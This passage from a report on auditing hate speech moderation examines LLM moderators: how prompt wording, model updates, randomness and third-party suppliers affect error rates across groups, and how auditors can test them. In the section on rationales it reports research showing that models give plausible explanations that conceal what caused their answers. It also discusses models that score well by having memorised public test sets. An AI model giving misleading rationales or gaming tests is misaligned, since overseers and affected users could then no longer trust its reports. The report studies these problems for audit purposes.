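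In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change this in its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The proposal would move the permission into a new Article 4a and extend it to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A platform that builds or uses a moderation classifier could then have a legal basis for checking whether it treats groups of speakers differently. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) described the AI part of the package as finalised in August. How much a platform can do depends on how strictly the adopted text and the regulators define necessity.

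Even in its widest form, the proposal would only permit platforms to measure bias. Article 10(5) also prohibits sharing the special category data with other parties. If the same condition applies under the new rule, a platform could publish its error rates by speaker group, but an outside auditor could not see the individual labels and would have to trust the platform's classification of its users.

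A separate omnibus proposal to amend the GDPR includes an exception for special category data that unintentionally end up in the training or operation of an AI system. This would be of little use to an auditor, who collects speaker labels on purpose, because companies relying on it would have to try to avoid such data and normally remove any they find.

### Finding out who wrote the posts

The simplest method is to ask users which groups they belong to. They know their own religion and sexual orientation better than software can infer them, and explicit consent satisfies Article 9. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. Users who have had posts removed may be keen to take part, while gay users who are not out may refuse to tell a platform about their orientation.

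Researchers can also get data from users instead of from the platform. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their own data, and the Digital Services Act entitles them to a statement of reasons for each restriction. Volunteers could donate both and say which groups they belong to. Researchers would need about 3,800 harmless posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 3%. A few dozen prolific volunteers could supply that many, but one person's posts tend to resemble each other, so a convincing study would need many more people. It would also need the text of removed posts, which the data users download may not include.

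A proxy is an indirect sign of group membership, such as a surname. American researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and 0.2% of all Black Americans and 0.05% of all white Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.12% for Black and 0.02% for white, so the probability that a person with this name and address is Black is 0.12 divided by 0.14, or about 86%.

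This works less well in Europe. France and Germany, for example, don't ask about ethnicity in their censuses, so the necessary tables don't exist. A Turkish surname may indicate where someone's grandparents came from, but not whether the person is religious. Names also don't indicate disability or sexual orientation.

Wrong guesses also distort the results. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 9% of harmless posts by one group and 3% of those by another, equally large group, and the proxy is right 80% of the time for both. The measured rates will be 7.8% and 4.2%, so the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 3.6. This calculation assumes that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to moderation, which is false if the proxy is dialect. Black users who write in standard English would count as white, so the comparison would measure the platform's treatment of a dialect rather than of Black users.

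### Measuring race without a list of races

Encryption can reduce the need for anyone to hold a list of who belongs to which group. In 2021 Meta described a plan to measure whether its products treat people of different races in the United States fairly. The plan combined surveys and estimates of race based on surnames and postcodes with secure multiparty computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. In 2022 Meta began inviting some American Instagram users to state their race in a voluntary survey run by the polling company YouGov. The encrypted answers were split between several outside institutions.

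Suppose a platform removed posts by three users, and an auditor wants to know how many of the users are Black. Each user's answer is recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no, then split into two numbers that add up to it.

| | Answer | Held by institution 1 | Held by institution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| User 2 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| User 3 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Neither institution can tell from its own numbers who is Black. Each publishes only its total, and subtracting one total from the other (10 − 8) shows that two of the three users are Black. With large random numbers and thousands of users, the same method can produce removal rates by race. Small groups still need protection, because a total for only three people reveals a lot about them. Adding a little random noise to published totals helps, but makes the figures for small groups less accurate.

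Meta's plan concerned the United States and described a method, but it did not report moderation errors by race. Encryption also doesn't make guesses based on surnames more accurate or turn removal rates into error rates. In Europe, encryption is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't replace the exception under Article 9, because the platform or pollster must lawfully collect the answers before splitting them.

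### The privacy objection

Speaker labels could endanger the people an audit is supposed to protect. A list of gay or Jewish users could leak, a government could demand it, or a company could later use it for advertising. Consent given on a platform is also less free if users fear that refusing will count against them. People who have never told anyone about their sexual orientation have good reason to object to software that guesses it.

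Supporters of measurement reply that not collecting the data doesn't stop discrimination and makes it impossible to prove. An audit needs only rates for each group, so it can use a few thousand volunteers, split their answers between institutions, and delete them when the calculation is finished. This argument is good for surveys with explicit consent but much weaker for proxies applied to every user, because those users never agreed and the platform would be creating sensitive records about millions of them to get an imprecise estimate.

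Auditors can study most of the errors that researchers have found in hate speech classifiers without knowing which group a post's author belongs to, because those errors concern posts about a group. The main exceptions involve dialect and reclaimed slurs. To measure how often Instagram removes a friendly greeting between two gay men that uses a reclaimed slur, an auditor has to know that the men are gay. Volunteers who are willing to say so are the most defensible source of that information.

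## What changes when a large language model does the moderating?

An LLM moderator reads the platform's rule each time it judges a post, whereas a conventional classifier has learned a rule from labelled examples. This should help with quoted insults and reclaimed slurs, which older systems often get wrong. It is much less clear whether LLM moderators narrow the gaps between groups, because platforms have published few error rates for them and apparently none by group. They also complicate audits because the verdict on the same post can change with the policy's wording or the model's version, and even between runs.

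### From a policy and a post to a verdict

To build a conventional hate speech classifier, a company has people label thousands of posts and trains software to reproduce their labels. The software is never given the rule itself, so if the company decides to allow quoted insults, it has to relabel posts and retrain the classifier.

To moderate with an LLM, the platform combines its instructions, the policy, the post and perhaps some of the surrounding conversation into one text, called a prompt. The model then writes an answer, usually a verdict and often a short rationale, whereas a classifier returns only a score. For the post by the woman insulted on the tram, a good answer would be "no violation", with the explanation that she is quoting an insult aimed at her.

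An LLM moderator can also have a threshold for removing content, and an auditor should ask what it is. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time and gives each possible continuation a probability. If it gives "violation" 60% and "no violation" 40%, the platform can act on the likelier verdict or require 90% before it removes anything.

Some models are built for moderation, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A platform gives the model its own policy and a post, and the model returns a verdict with written reasoning. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on complex risks, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on every post. A platform might therefore use a cheaper classifier to pick out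 suspicious posts and have the LLM judge only those. The LLM could not then catch violations that the classifier missed.

### Where platforms use LLM moderators

Most public information about moderation by LLMs concerns Meta. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a test in which LLMs beat both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta was testing enforcement tools built on LLMs and would soon use fewer outside moderators. On the same day, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", which would begin only where the new systems had consistently outperformed the old ones.

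heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta by June. Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson attributes the 50% figure to Meta.

An LLM that handles half of the review requests may make only a small share of all moderation decisions. If older software decides 90 of 100 cases alone and sends 10 for review, the LLM decides 5. Those 5 are probably among the hardest cases, though, so they may include a large share of the quoted insults and reclaimed slurs.

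Meta says people still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. Other appeals also usually go to human reviewers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

Meta also uses LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure that they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This gives human reviewers more time for likely violations, but it can cause under-enforcement that an audit of those reviewers would not find. Suppose 100 attacks on Roma and 100 attacks on Jews enter the queue. The LLM wrongly clears 30 of the attacks on Roma and 10 of those on Jews, and reviewers catch 90% of the rest. The reviewers are equally accurate for both groups, but the platform removes 63 attacks on Roma and 81 on Jews.

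There is less information about other platforms. Pinterest uses an LLM to label posts so it can measure how common violations are, which is different from letting the LLM decide what to remove. TikTok publishes the share of removals that are automated but does not separate LLMs from older software. Adding a separate line for LLM moderators to the Commission's reporting template would let readers compare their precision and recall with those of older classifiers.

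### What Meta's own tests leave open

Meta tests its new systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and says it checks them for fairness as well as accuracy. It reports that in early tests, an AI system found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Its other examples concern scams and impersonation, and none of the published results show how the systems treat posts about Muslims or disabled people.

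If the experienced reviewers used as the reference misunderstand an expression in Palestinian Arabic, a model that repeats their mistake will be scored as correct. To notice this, Meta would need reviewers who know the dialect and separate results for it.

Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. But Meta employees' complaints about languages other than English suggest that covering a language doesn't mean judging it accurately. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) acknowledges that some languages and dialects may be harder to moderate. The measure it lists against this risk is speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, which turns speech into text but doesn't prevent a moderator from misunderstanding that text.

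Users and campaigners have also reported more mistakes since the new systems arrived. Repro Uncensored counted 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, about six times the rate in 2025, when it counted 210 in the whole year (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). The count does not show how many of these decisions an LLM made or how many were wrong.

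Meta's overall figure for wrongful removals is not much help either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content users produced in a quarter was "removed incorrectly". The denominator is all content, not removals, so the figure could be this low even if Meta removed every harmless post about a small minority.

Soon after Meta announced its plans, the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked for better evidence in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible reduction in false positives and the better coverage of smaller languages, but called for regular audits of actual performance and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*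 (2026) announced research towards guidance for the whole industry. One respondent, CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism, argued that context-dependent hate remains hard for automated systems to recognise. Its submission gives examples but no error rates.

### What independent tests show about groups

LLMs can moderate considerably better than a platform's older software. Shukla and colleagues gave several language models Twitch's community guidelines and asked them to judge comments without showing them labelled examples. The models outperformed Twitch's AutoMod, but the researchers compared results across groups only for AutoMod, so their study cannot show whether the models' mistakes affected all groups equally.

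The largest comparison of groups is *Model-Dependent Moderation*, which Fasching and Lelkes published in 2025. They tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Four were general-purpose LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the other three were moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores. They agreed more about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about groups defined by education or class.

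A platform that switches from one of these models to another could therefore change which groups it protects best, even if its policy stayed the same. When two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong under any single rule, but the disagreement doesn't show which one, so it isn't an error rate. The sentences were also artificial, and companies have since released newer models.

Other evidence suggests that LLMs still have trouble judging harm as the people affected would. The detection tools that did poorly in the study by Suvarna and colleagues included OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Two smaller models did better after the researchers trained them on labels from the study, so some of the mistakes are correctable. But a model that has learned to predict what women or Asian people find toxic may still misapply a platform's rule, which can cover less or more than what these groups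 find toxic.

There is much less evidence about dialects and languages. Stanusch and colleagues found major inconsistencies when they questioned Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini about elections in ten languages, but their study measured when the chatbots refused to answer, not how they would judge a user's post. The findings about African-American English mostly concern older classifiers. A model trained on far more text in the dialect might do better, or it might have learned the same prejudices from that text.

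This evidence suggests that a good LLM moderator would make fewer mistakes overall, especially when the context of a slur is clear, but it does not yet justify expecting equal error rates between groups. An auditor could test this more directly by running both real posts and sentence templates like Wang and Song's through the platform's actual prompt.

### A study that follows models over time

Models can also change between audits without announcement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system for detecting such changes. It repeatedly prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social and political topics, in English and in Chinese translation, and recorded when they refused.

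Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. The researchers also found changes that no company had announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more texts related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues point out that both subjects were in the news at the time, but this does not show why the models changed.

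The study mostly tests what models will write rather than whether they correctly judge what users have written. Only OpenAI's moderation service received the texts as posts to evaluate. An encyclopedia article is also very different from a hateful comment. The results therefore don't show whether an LLM moderator over-enforces against Jews or Palestinians.

An LLM moderator may refuse to process a post because it contains a slur or mentions abortion. It then returns no verdict, so the platform needs a default. Leaving all such posts up could increase under-enforcement, while removing them all could increase over-enforcement. An auditor should count missing verdicts separately for each group and check what the platform did with those posts.

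The study's design is more useful to an auditor than its findings. Because the texts stayed the same, a lasting change in the responses must have come from the models or the software around them. An auditor can run the same kind of test by repeatedly submitting a fixed set of stored posts.

### When the wording changes the verdict

Rewording a policy can change how an LLM judges the same post, even when the change isn't meant to alter the policy. Some wordings may also affect one group more than another. In this invented example, an auditor runs 1,000 harmless posts about each of two groups through the same model, using three wordings of a rule, all of which lawyers consider equivalent.

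| Wording of the rule | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attacks people because of their religion" | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| "Attacks people on the basis of religion" | 7% | 3% | 4 points |
| "Contains an attack based on religion" | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

If the platform uses the second wording, its gap is 4 points, and the auditor should report that figure. The other two rows suggest an easy remedy. They also show why an auditor shouldn't paraphrase the policy for convenience, since that would test a different moderator from the one users face.

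An LLM moderator's prompt often contains more than the platform's public policy. Human moderators also follow unpublished guidance, such as Meta's on attacks against part of a group, and an LLM would need that guidance in its prompt to apply the same rule. An outside researcher who gives a model only the published policy may therefore find "errors" that the platform's own system would not make. A hired auditor can ask for the full prompt, because Article 5(2) of the audit regulation gives auditors access to a platform's documentation, procedures and IT systems.

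### When an update changes the verdict

An annual error rate can hide a serious problem that began with a model update. Suppose a platform misses 10% of attacks on disabled people for nine months, then changes its model and misses 40% for the remaining three. If the number of attacks is the same every month, the annual rate is 17.5%, less than half the rate after the update.

The remedy starts with a log. For each decision, or at least for a random sample, the platform should record:

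- the exact model version and its settings, including any threshold;
- the full prompt, with the policy, hidden instructions and any examples;
- the post and the surrounding conversation that the model saw;
- the verdict and the rationale;
- any later decision by a human reviewer or on appeal.

With these records, an auditor can calculate error rates for each version and replay old posts through a new one. Replaying the same posts is a more sensitive test than drawing a new sample after each update. For example, if the auditor has stored 500 posts attacking disabled people, the old version might catch 400 of them and the new one 375.

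| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches it** | 360 | 40 |
| **Old version misses it** | 15 | 85 |

Only the 55 posts on which the two versions disagree provide evidence about the change. If the update had made no difference, these posts should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests, so recall has almost certainly fallen. With two separate samples of 500 attacks each, the same drop from 80% to 75% would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level.

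A test set of stored posts needs regular updates because new insults appear. A set from two years ago could show steady recall while the moderator misses much of what people write now. The auditor should therefore keep a fixed core of posts for comparing versions of the moderator and regularly add recent ones. Platforms may object that keeping removed posts conflicts with their duty to limit how long they store personal data. Keeping only a small random sample, without names or account numbers, would reduce the conflict, though some posts identify people by their content.

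The audit regulation implicitly supports this approach. In recital 25, the European Commission says auditors should choose methods suited to systems that are updated repeatedly. For applications based on large language models, auditors should first examine the platform's internal controls. If those are weak or inconclusive, they should combine several methods, such as studying logs and testing the system in a simulated environment. The recital's examples are chat functions and recommender systems rather than moderation, but recital 28 lists moderation systems among the algorithms that need particular attention, and recital 29 calls for methods adapted to the underlying technology, "such as generative models or other classifiers".

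None of these recitals requires a platform to create the log described above, but some binding provisions help indirectly. Article 5(1) requires a platform to give the auditor the indicators it uses to monitor its compliance, including "all present and historical measurements". Meta says it continuously evaluates every model it deploys, so its auditor could ask to see how the results changed after each update. The regulation's definition of a misstatement also covers errors in the testing environment, which could include a platform letting the auditor test a newer or better model than the one it uses to moderate users' posts.

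### When the same model disagrees with itself

An LLM can reach different verdicts on the same post because the software often picks each word partly at random. A platform can remove most of this variation by setting the model to always choose the most likely word, but small differences in how computers process requests may still change a close verdict. Stanusch and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests of chatbots many times, and the same applies to LLM moderators.

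If a model has a 30% chance of removing each of 100 friendly greetings that contain a reclaimed slur, one run will remove about 30 of them. A second run will also remove about 30, but only about 9 of those will be greetings that the first run removed. A single run is enough to estimate the 30% false positive rate if the sample is large, but the auditor needs repeated runs to discover that chance decides which greetings stay up.

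This also affects appeals. If the platform handled appeals by running the same model again, it would restore about 70% of the wrongly removed greetings, even if the model ignored what users wrote in their appeals. A high rate of successful appeals could then look like evidence of careful review.

Auditors must be careful not to improve the system they are testing. If they ran each post five times and took the majority verdict, they would count about 16 removals instead of 30, which would be correct only if the platform also used the majority of five runs. Otherwise, they should average the error rates of the individual runs and report separately how often verdicts changed between runs. Posts about one group may receive unstable verdicts much more often than posts about another, even when the error rates for the two groups are similar.

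### When the model belongs to someone else

Most platforms use LLMs built by other companies, according to ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a report on the human rights risks of LLM moderation. A platform may therefore not know what data the supplier trained the model on or what changed in the latest update. It may also lose access to an old version when the supplier retires it, which makes a replay impossible.

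Under Article 5(3) of the audit regulation, a platform must help its auditor analyse information and carry out tests, "including where the information requested by the auditing organisation" is held by a contractor. The European Commission gives vendors of IT solutions as an example in recital 13. These duties bind only the platform, so a platform that signs a contract with a supplier without securing access for auditors may be unable to provide it later. The contract should guarantee advance notice of model updates, access to old versions until the audit is complete, and answers to the auditor's questions. Independent researchers cannot rely on Article 5 because it applies only to hired auditors.

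Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. The platform and its auditor can each keep an exact copy of the model, although the copy does not reveal what was in the training data. The auditor would still need the platform's prompt and settings to reproduce its decisions.

When platforms use the same model supplier, there is another risk that an audit of a single platform cannot detect. If two platforms each miss 20% of attacks on a group and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same attack only 4% of the time. If they use the same model in the same way, that could rise to 20%. They could also make the same wrongful removals, so an activist whose harmless post is removed from one platform may find that others remove it too. ECNL warns that protest and dissident speech is often under-represented in training data, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A regulator could look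 for these mistakes by having several platforms run the same posts through their moderation systems.

### Can an auditor trust the rationale?

A model's rationale makes its verdict easier to check, but may not reveal what caused the verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with examples whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", but justified their choice without mentioning the pattern. In a test involving social stereotypes, the models also gave plausible explanations for biased answers without mentioning the stereotype. Newer models may behave differently, but these results show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

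A model's rationale for a moderation decision may omit the influence of the group mentioned in the post. Suppose a model removes a joke about Muslims and gives the rationale that it is "demeaning". The auditor can replace "Muslims" with "Christians" and run it again. If the joke now stays up because it is "light-hearted", the group influenced the verdict, although neither rationale mentions it. The auditor can also test the stated reason by removing the phrase the model labelled demeaning. If the verdict stays the same, the phrase probably did not decide it.

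Rationales are still useful for finding mistakes. If the model's rationale describes the quoted insult in the tram post as the woman's own opinion, an auditor can see what went wrong. Sorting a few hundred wrong verdicts by their rationales may suggest which part of the policy needs rewriting, but the auditor should confirm this by changing the prompt and running the posts again.

Platforms should be especially careful when they copy a model's rationales into their statements of reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act entitles users to the facts and circumstances behind a decision. A rationale that had no influence on the decision could sound convincing but give the user nothing useful to contest.

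Rationales can mislead human reviewers too. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to find and report illegal posts in an imitation social media feed and choose the provision of German law that each post broke. Some saw a single AI suggestion with a rationale, some saw arguments for and against several provisions, and others had no help. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it did not improve people's written explanations and sometimes made them worse.

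The participants were reporting posts as ordinary users, so trained moderators might be harder to mislead. Still, the result casts doubt on human review in which a moderator sees the LLM's verdict and rationale first. If the moderator nearly always agrees with the LLM, the review may add little independent scrutiny. An auditor can check this by showing some reviewers the verdict with the post and others only the post, then comparing the two sets of reviewers' error rates for each group.

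### Test posts the model may have seen

An LLM may do well on a public test because its training data included the answers. HateXplain, ToxiGen and HateCheck have been online for years, so a recent model could have learned some of their posts and labels. Its score would then overstate how well it judges new posts.

Memorisation of test data could also distort the comparison between groups. HateCheck covers seven groups, including Muslims and disabled people but not Roma or Jews. A model that had memorised it might appear fairer than it is, because the test omits the groups for which memorisation would give the model no advantage.

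The best remedy for memorised test posts is a private test set of posts written after the supplier finished collecting training data. The auditor should compare the model's results on public and private posts of similar difficulty. If the model catches 95% of attacks in the public set but 80% in the private one, memorisation is a likely explanation, though the newer posts may also contain unfamiliar insults.

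A private test set can lose its value the first time an auditor uses it, because if the auditor sends the posts to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could store them and use them in training. The contract should prohibit this, and the auditor should replace some of the posts each year. Keeping the set private also prevents anyone outside the audit from checking whether the labels are sensible. Publishing a small sample and removing those posts from the test would be a fair compromise.

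### LLMs as labellers

LLMs can also make audits much cheaper by judging the posts that an auditor uses to score the moderator. Pinterest and Meta now use AI to help measure how common violations are.

The labeller and the moderator may make the same mistakes. Suppose users write 1,000 attacks on a group and the moderator misses 300, so its actual false negative rate is 30%. The auditor then labels the posts with the same model or a closely related one.

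| Labeller | Caught attacks it recognises (of 700) | Missed attacks it recognises (of 300) | Measured false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related model | 690 | 60 | 60 of 750 = 8% |
| Unrelated model | 630 | 270 | 270 of 900 = 30% |

The related model detects nearly everything the moderator caught but overlooks most of what it missed, so the moderator looks almost four times better than it is. The unrelated model overlooks a tenth of what the moderator caught and a tenth of what it missed, so it still gives the right rate. In practice, no two models are completely unrelated, because they are trained on much of the same text. Using a model from another company helps, but it does not replace human judgement.

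A change in labelling can also look like a change on the platform. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose in late 2025 after it changed its reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. Switching from people to AI could have a larger effect. A company should have both people and AI label the same posts for some time before comparing the new figures with the old ones.

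To correct an LLM's labels, people have to judge a random sample of the posts it labeled as attacks and another of those it labeled as harmless. In the next example, a platform has left up 100,000 posts about each of two groups, and the LLM labels 1,000 in each set as attacks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the LLM labelled as attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed by people in a sample of 200 | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
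| Estimated attacks among them | 900 | 800 |
| Posts the LLM labelled as harmless | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Attacks people found in a sample of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1%) |
| Estimated attacks among them | 99 | 990 |
| **Corrected total of missed attacks** | **999** | **1,790** |

Based on the LLM's labels alone, the platform missed the same number of attacks on both groups. After correction, it missed nearly twice as many on group B as on the other group. Checking only the posts that the LLM had labelled as attacks would have suggested that the platform missed fewer attacks on group B, because people rejected more of those labels for that group.

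If the auditor had pooled the human labels, both groups would have received the same corrected total, and the difference between them would have disappeared. The reviewers should judge the posts without seeing the LLM's label, so that its mistakes don't influence their judgments.

The estimate is uncertain, mainly because the ten attacks in group B's harmless sample are scaled up to 990. The true number could plausibly be between about 480 and 1,800. More human labels would narrow this range, and collecting them is practical. At 30 seconds per post, people need 10 hours to judge the 1,200 sampled posts for one group, compared with more than 800 hours to read all 100,000.
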